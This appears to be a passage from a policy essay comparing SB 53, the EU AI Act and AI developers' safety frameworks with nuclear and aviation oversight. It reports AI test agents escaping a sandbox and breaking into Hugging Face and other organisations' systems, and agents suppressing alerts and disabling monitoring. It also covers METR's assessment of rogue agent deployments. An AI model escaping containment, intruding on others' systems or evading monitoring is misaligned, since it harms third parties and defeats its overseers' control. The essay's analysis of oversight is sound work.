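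The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The legislature decided how much harm counts as catastrophic, but left the developer to decide which capabilities would create that risk and which safeguards are enough.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. An official who thought a developer had set its threshold too high could object publicly, but the developer would still have complied with the law. SB 53 therefore holds developers to specifications they write themselves, so a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. HSE, by contrast,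 could challenge the EPR's architecture because it had its own principles to compare the design with.

An earlier draft would have required developers to have yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, but the enacted law does not require them. The auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so they too might have passed a developer whose protocol set a weak threshold. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure.

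The law also gives the Attorney General a source of information besides the documents. A developer may not punish employees who manage the risk of safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General. At Boeing, flight-test staff knew about a change to MCAS that the certification file did not describe, so such knowledge can be more useful than another report. But the late changes removed this protection for contractors.

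### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (the bill SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The developer chooses its own risk tiers and does not have to wait for approval.

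Besides reading documents, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can therefore object to a danger even if the developer has kept every promise in its framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller document it keeps for the European code. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. For a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, it gives no tiers and calls its whole approach exploratory. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A reader who received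 this record could ask whether the reasoning still held. DeepMind's reviewers could not answer that question from the papers, because DeepMind's safety case included no measurable sign that it had expired.

OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception saves work on a report that will soon be obsolete, but the older model may stay in use after the new one appears.

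### Two posts for a year's reading

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, the same proposed budget included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for SB 53. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both SB 53 requests open, so the final figures may differ.

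The two AI positions are for setting up channels for developers and the public to submit incident reports and risk summaries. The proposal does not mention anyone to judge whether a summary is convincing.

A rough estimate of the staff needed for that starts with the number of models. Assume 25 major releases a year, a figure chosen for illustration and not a count. If each received as much attention as DeepMind's safety case, about four person-months, the work would take

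25 × 4 = 100 person-months,

or 100 / 12 ≈ 8.3 full-time reviewers. Two people who did nothing else could finish six reviews a year and would leave 19 undone. The estimate allows for only one round, so checking the developers' answers and revised documents would take more people.

At the $309,000 per position in the emergency office's request, 8.3 reviewers would cost about $2.6 million a year. That is modest compared with ONR's work on the EPR, which cost about £5.8 million a year for a single reactor design. Recruiting reviewers may be harder than paying them, since developers want people with the same skills.

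If California had too few reviewers, no visible queue would form, because a developer can release its model whether or not anybody has read the report. At Gateway 2, by contrast, a shortage of reviewers delays construction.

### What OpenAI had written about containment

Two sets of incidents in 2026 can be used to check what the documents contained. In July OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of two models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean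 there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

In May, OpenAI's framework had one sentence on the subject: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is a closed environment for running software, and egress means outgoing connections. OpenAI listed this among its measures against insider threats, in a chapter on securing its models. The chapter did not discuss protecting other people's computers from a model under test.

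Most of the framework concerned models that OpenAI had released, though it covered internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight. If a model's risks were too high, OpenAI would not deploy it without further safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against harm by customers, but the July agents caused damage before OpenAI had decided whether to deploy them.

A careful reader could have found this gap. The framework's highest cyber tier describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that tier, and the test sandbox is itself a defended system that such a model might escape. The framework did not explain how to contain the model during the test, and SB 53 did not give any official the task of asking.

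This judgement benefits from hindsight, which Johnson and Holloway warned about. But both the tier and the sentence on sandboxes were in the framework before the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports, from the lawsuit, that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

It is still disputed how much of the fault lay in the specification. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the testing environment "flawed and exploitable" in a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If OpenAI failed to build the isolation it had described, it made an execution error that nobody could have found by reading the framework. If the sandbox matched the description and the agents escaped anyway, the requirement was too weak.

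Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify, if its account is right. A misunderstanding with the company that helped run its tests left the models able to reach the internet. Anthropic could have written in good faith that the tests ran offline, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it, so finding the error required someone to check the connection.

### Was the July attack a reportable incident?

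SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the accounts of the July attack describe none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident fits the definition. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack rather than whether they would deceive OpenAI. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deception. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well if its models simply used a connection that should not have been there.

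The law's definition of an incident has a gap if a model can break into another company's systems without triggering a report. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the July attack publicly, but a law on incident reporting should not have to depend on a company doing so.

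### A lawsuit over public assurances

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He alleges that the company misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below the $1 million available under SB 53. He may have had several reasons for choosing the older laws, but they let him challenge unsafe testing directly, without first finding that OpenAI had broken a promise in the framework.

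OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case shows that safety documents can be useful even if no reader finds the fault in time. A written assurance records what the company claimed, so a prosecutor can later compare the claim with what happened. That may make developers more careful, but it may also make them write vaguely, particularly since SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

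### Trust, verification and who sets the limits

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published a defence of California's approach, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). According to the paper, governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, but those that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws.

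The first half of this argument is strong, because a legislature that fixed detailed capability thresholds in 2023 might well have chosen bad ones, and England's experience with Class 0 shows how long a government can leave a bad rule in place. The second half depends on somebody checking, but SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The Attorney General can investigate with other powers and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, but the most visible verification so far has followed an attack.

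The Carnegie paper acknowledges that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which at least gives the office someone who has studied the law closely.

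In Britain, the Commons business committee was less patient in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found. Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

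If independent verification were the only change, experts would just check that each company had met its own standard. The committee therefore wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. DeepMind had left it to society to set the exact threshold for severe harm, and under this proposal ministers would set it. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits and could block releases and pause dangerous training and testing. Material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment, which Boeing's MCAS did not get when it was changed.

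Ministers could still set the wrong limit. The committee partly recognises this, since it says companies, the public and Parliament should know what evidence supports a limit and how to challenge it. A reviewer inside the regulator would need the same right, or the regulator would be checking designs against a rule it had reason to doubt.

Neither Britain nor Australia yet requires independent checks on AI developers by law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or block it, and that developers deal with AISI voluntarily. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would seek international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).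 Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would make independent evaluation compulsory and create a regulator to enforce it. An Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to laboratories, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

### METR's look inside four companies

Some evaluators already have more than documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company's practices as a whole instead of waiting for a model's release. This fills a gap in California's public documents, because developers write transparency reports only when they release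 a model.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to get worse within months.

The July attack differed from that scenario because OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test. But METR was examining what agents might do inside a developer before release, while OpenAI's framework dealt mainly with released models. METR's choice of question may have been as valuable as its access.

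The companies could not veto METR's report, which was an improvement on the earlier agreement with Anthropic. But they could leave without an announcement at any time before they approved the release of their information, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether a fifth joined and left. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR reported a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

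METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies is a subtler source of pressure. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Many careful authors would drop a claim they could not defend, but losing the comparisons matters more, because differences between similar designs are one of the few things that can show a reviewer what is missing.

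### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in the week of California's lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
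- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.

Transluce's task is closest to a search for specification errors. A company can run a test correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if the test leaves out the dangerous case, as Boeing's simulator sessions left out the cockpit warnings. An evaluator who can read the test, run it and question its author is more likely to notice the omission than one who reads only the score.

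Access to the monitoring systems should help too, because a document that lists monitoring as a safeguard cannot show whether the alerts still work. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

But OpenAI chose these evaluators and decides what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will publish its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The evaluators' independence will also depend on who pays them, whether OpenAI can block them from publishing, and what happens if one of them says a training run should stop.

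Evaluators may also become too familiar with the companies they assess. The FAA delegated approvals to engineers who worked at Boeing, and Boeing put some of them under pressure. OpenAI's evaluators work for other organisations, which should protect them, but METR now has working relationships with several of the companies it assesses. A government that wanted an independent second opinion would recruit from the same small group of specialists.
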